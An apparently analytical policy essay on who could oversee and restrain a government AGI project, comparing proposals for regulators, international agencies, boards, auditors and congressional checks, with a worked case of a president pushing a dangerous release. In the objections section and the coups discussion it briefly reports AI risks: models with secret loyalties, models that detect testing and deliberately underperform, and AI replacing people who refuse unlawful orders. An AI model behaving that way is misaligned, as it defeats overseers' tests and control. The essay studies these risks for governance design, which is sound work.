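*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions. A national regulator would review the risks before a large training run, receive reports on how data centres use their chips, and eventually decide on release after independent tests. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states that failed the agency's checks could not import the most advanced chips. A partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies would train the largest models, and the agency could inspect the partnership too.

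This is much closer to structural separation than a board inside the project, but the separation is incomplete. Belfield models his agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes and inspects nuclear energy, and he wants the new agency to have the same dual mandate. It would therefore combine duties as the Atomic Energy Commission did, though it would not own any models. He also wrote the regulator's rules for companies, so lawmakers would have to say expressly that the rules cover a partnership run by governments.

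Allies would have limited power inside the partnership. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and to notify or consult the others, who could object or leave. He also describes "multiparty control", which would give allies more power by having the chips start a large training run only after every partner had approved it with a cryptographic key. Each ally could then veto the training run, but not what the United States did with a finished model.

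China would probably stay outside Belfield's agency, so verification between rivals would need its own arrangement. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a research project for this at one of the Department of Energy's laboratories, separate from the AGI project. Verification is technically harder here than in nuclear arms control, because an inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a rack of chips looks the same whatever it is computing. Chips might help if they were designed to prevent their use without a licence or in a large cluster. One estimate is that a convincing prototype of a more flexible device would take about 18 months of concentrated work, while RAND expects hardware of this kind to take several years to develop and deploy.

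Even with perfect verification of this kind, China would learn mostly about the size of America's training runs, and much less about how the US government tested a model or used it at home.

### Sharing control among the branches of government

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) addresses a different danger, that a head of government or a project's leader could use advanced AI to seize power. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials willing to take part, but AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. The report's remedy is to prevent anyone from having sole control. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one would command enough of it to stage a coup. Auditors would search models for "secret loyalties", hidden training that makes a model serve one person. The report also advises against a single central project unless one is needed to reduce other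 risks.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests ways for Congress and the courts to oversee the executive branch's use of AI. Agencies would log their use of AI, and software would report suspicious behaviour directly to a court or a congressional committee. Whistleblowers in national security work could talk to Congress, and GAO, Congress's auditor, would get more capacity to audit secret systems. A central AI project would have a board drawn from several groups, compulsory outside audits and a sunset clause, which would end its legal authority on a fixed date. The sunset clause is useful because even a president who had weakened the overseers would need a vote of Congress to continue the project.

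*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls for controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use the technology unchecked. The nuclear chain of command provides that check only below the president. Two officers must act together to launch an American land-based missile, but the president can order the launch without anyone else's approval.

Committees need staff who can understand the information committees receive. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it defunded the office in 1995, and Forethought wants to revive it. Norway's parliament is better equipped. It elects a seven-member committee that can use its own technical staff to search the intelligence services' archives and computer systems, though it cannot give the services orders.

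Private auditors with security clearances could add expertise. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US government on secret weapons work for decades. In 2019 the Pentagon let its contract with the group lapse, and the NNSA stepped in to keep it going. An auditor that the project can drop has a reason to soften its criticism. The accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 has the same weakness, since each company hires its own auditor. For a government project, GAO could choose the auditors for a fixed term, Congress could pay them, and the law could bar them from other work for the project.

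Departments could also inspect each other, as two of them already do with pathogen laboratories. The Departments of War and Energy could test each other's models. Both have secure computers and staff with security clearances, so this would be the quickest design to set up.

In the table, "open" marks a point that the proposals leave undecided.

| Overseer | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | What they may see | What they may stop | Who hears of it |
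|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI project board | President, with Senate consent | Open | Data centres, staff, safety cases | Training and deployment | Open |
| Special inspector general | President, usually with Senate consent | President | Nearly all records | Nothing | Congress; the public, minus secrets |
| Belfield's national regulator | Open | Open | Risk assessments, chip use, the model | Training and release | Open |
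| Belfield's international agency | Open | Open | Chip use; later, data centres | Nothing directly, but members could withhold chips | Member states |
| Allied partners | Their own governments | Their own governments | Training plans, some test results | Training, if the chips need every partner's key | Partner governments |
| Congressional committees | Congress | Congress | Logs and alerts | Spending, by passing a law | Congress; sometimes the public |
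| Cleared auditors | Whoever hires them | Whoever hires them | The model, on site | Nothing | Whoever hires them |
| A second department | Head of government | Head of government | The model and its records | Whatever the law allows | Both departments |

### A month before the summit

Suppose the US government has trained a model and the president has promised to release it at a summit in 30 days. The project's staff discover that the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, a capability on the list of those that should stop a release. The president wants to release it anyway.

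Hastings-Woodhouse's reporting system works well in this case, since the president, the board and the audit team all know within hours. The power to halt training is useless, however, because training has finished. The case therefore depends on the board. She says the board should be able to halt the deployment of a model, but her plan has a gap because public release is not among her example checkpoints.

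The voting rule could decide whether a model is released. If release needs approval from a supermajority of four on a five-member board, two members with doubts can block it. If release goes ahead unless a simple majority orders a halt, they need a third vote to stop it.

The president could also argue that a launch at a summit is diplomacy, and so outside the board's remit. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety and leaves strategy to others, but concedes that the line between them is blurred. If that argument failed, he could dismiss three members and leave the board without a quorum. If the board only had the power to halt releases, nobody would then be left to stop this one. If releases required the board's approval, he would have to wait for the Senate to confirm new members or release the model unlawfully, because US law does not normally let a president fill such seats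 with acting members.

A time limit could undo the approval rule. *Certified Safe* draws lessons from American drug law, which from 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object to a new drug. In the early 1960s, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, which causes birth defects, off general sale by repeatedly requesting more data, which restarted the clock. Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962. If an AI law treated a regulator's silence as approval after three weeks, the project could delay its answers until the deadline passed. Kelsey also had the advantage that the drug company she was resisting could not dismiss her.

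In Belfield's scheme, the national regulator could refuse the release, but only if the president could not replace its head. The allies would probably learn of the test result and could threaten to withdraw. Their withdrawal would take money, staff and chips from the next model, but it would not stop this one. The international inspectors might find no violation, because the training run could have complied with every rule.

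The threat to withhold chips is also weak against the United States. Taiwan and South Korea make essential parts of the supply, but they rely on American protection. The threat would be far stronger if the UAE owned the model, so Belfield's scheme would restrain a small state's government much better than the American one.

Forethought's alerts would reach a congressional committee in time for a hearing, and the publicity might change the president's mind. Congress would be very unlikely to pass a law within a month, especially over his veto. It could use the yearly defence bill to bar agencies in advance from spending money on releasing a model until GAO's auditors have certified the tests. In many parliamentary systems, the prime minister's party would also control the committee, so even a hearing might not happen.

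Cleared auditors could repeat the test and settle an honest dispute over the evidence within days, but they could not stop a president who accepted the evidence and went ahead. Cross-inspection has the same weakness. The energy secretary would find it hard to ignore a bad report from the Department of War, but the president could order both secretaries to drop the matter.

### Objections

Delay could matter a great deal if a rival were close behind. A month's pause would use up a ninth of a nine-month US lead over China, but all of a two-week lead. Officials who want to go faster have a reason to exaggerate how close the rival is. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore make an office separate from the builders responsible for intelligence on foreign progress. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists came to think wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less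 cautious.

Speed also carries strategic risks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a US national project could push China into a race or lead it to threaten sabotage. In the test case, the objection to delay is weak because postponing a public launch need not slow research, but it is much stronger against halting a training run.

Each additional overseer could leak secrets, but a board of five with a few dozen staff would add little risk to a project that employs thousands. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging spy in the Manhattan Project, was one of its physicists. The risk grows when other countries join. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* predicts that more participants would make secrets harder to protect and decisions slower.

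Overseers may see only what the project chooses to show them. Test results may also mislead them, because some models can detect when they are being tested and deliberately do badly. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which earlier versions of a company's AI designed most of the controls on the current version. Overseers would then be checking safeguards that few people fully understand.

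Human reviewers may also fall behind. Hastings-Woodhouse calculates that if AI made research 30 times faster, oversight could need at least 30 times as many hours, so a team of 20 would have to grow to 600. She would limit the speedup instead. Forethought suggests using AI to read the logs. That would help only if the auditing model came from another supplier, since a model from the same project might have the same faults or secret loyalties.

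*AI-Enabled Coups* says that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but lists government oversight as one that nobody can remove alone. This looks too optimistic given what has happened to America's nuclear and privacy boards since January 2025. Its other example, limits built into the technology, is more promising. If running the model required keys from an oversight board, a court and the project, a leader who dismissed the board would still not have its key.

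American constitutional law makes the problem worse. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that Congress may not appoint officials who enforce the law, and in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove, such as the head of GAO, may not exercise executive power. In 2020 it struck down a limit on the president's power to dismiss the single head of an agency. The overseers best protected from the president can therefore only investigate and report, while a board with binding power would depend on the president to appoint its members.

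The last restraint may be people who refuse to carry out an order. Forethought cites South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) says this discretion among police and soldiers helps tie a government to its people, and expects automation to weaken it. Automation could also weaken this restraint inside an AI project. Today a president needs engineers to release a model, and enough resignations could stop the release, but a project run largely by AI systems would need far fewer willing people.

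### What already exists in law

Many components of independent oversight already exist outside AI. The US State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy have dissent procedures, and US inspectors general have had legal powers since 1978. Government agencies also inspect each other's pathogen laboratories. The closest equivalent for AI is the European Commission's power to have a general-purpose model withdrawn from the market, but that power probably does not cover a defence model used only within a ministry.

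No country is publicly known to have a board with binding power over a secret government-built model. The nearest working example is probably in the Netherlands, where since 2018 the intelligence services have needed approval from an independent three-member board before using their most intrusive powers. Its members have included former judges and a technical expert, and parliament helps choose them. The board reviews surveillance requests, so it would need a new law and more technical staff to review models.

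Belfield's agency, chip agreement and partnership are only proposals. The United States and its allies do control chip exports, but no international inspector decides who qualifies. The nuclear system he uses as a model also took a long time to build. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, but states agreed on its standard inspection rules only in the early 1970s.

Rival governments have inspected each other's secret weapons industries. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They could check what left the factory without seeing how the other side designed its missiles. The treaty that allowed these inspections ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.
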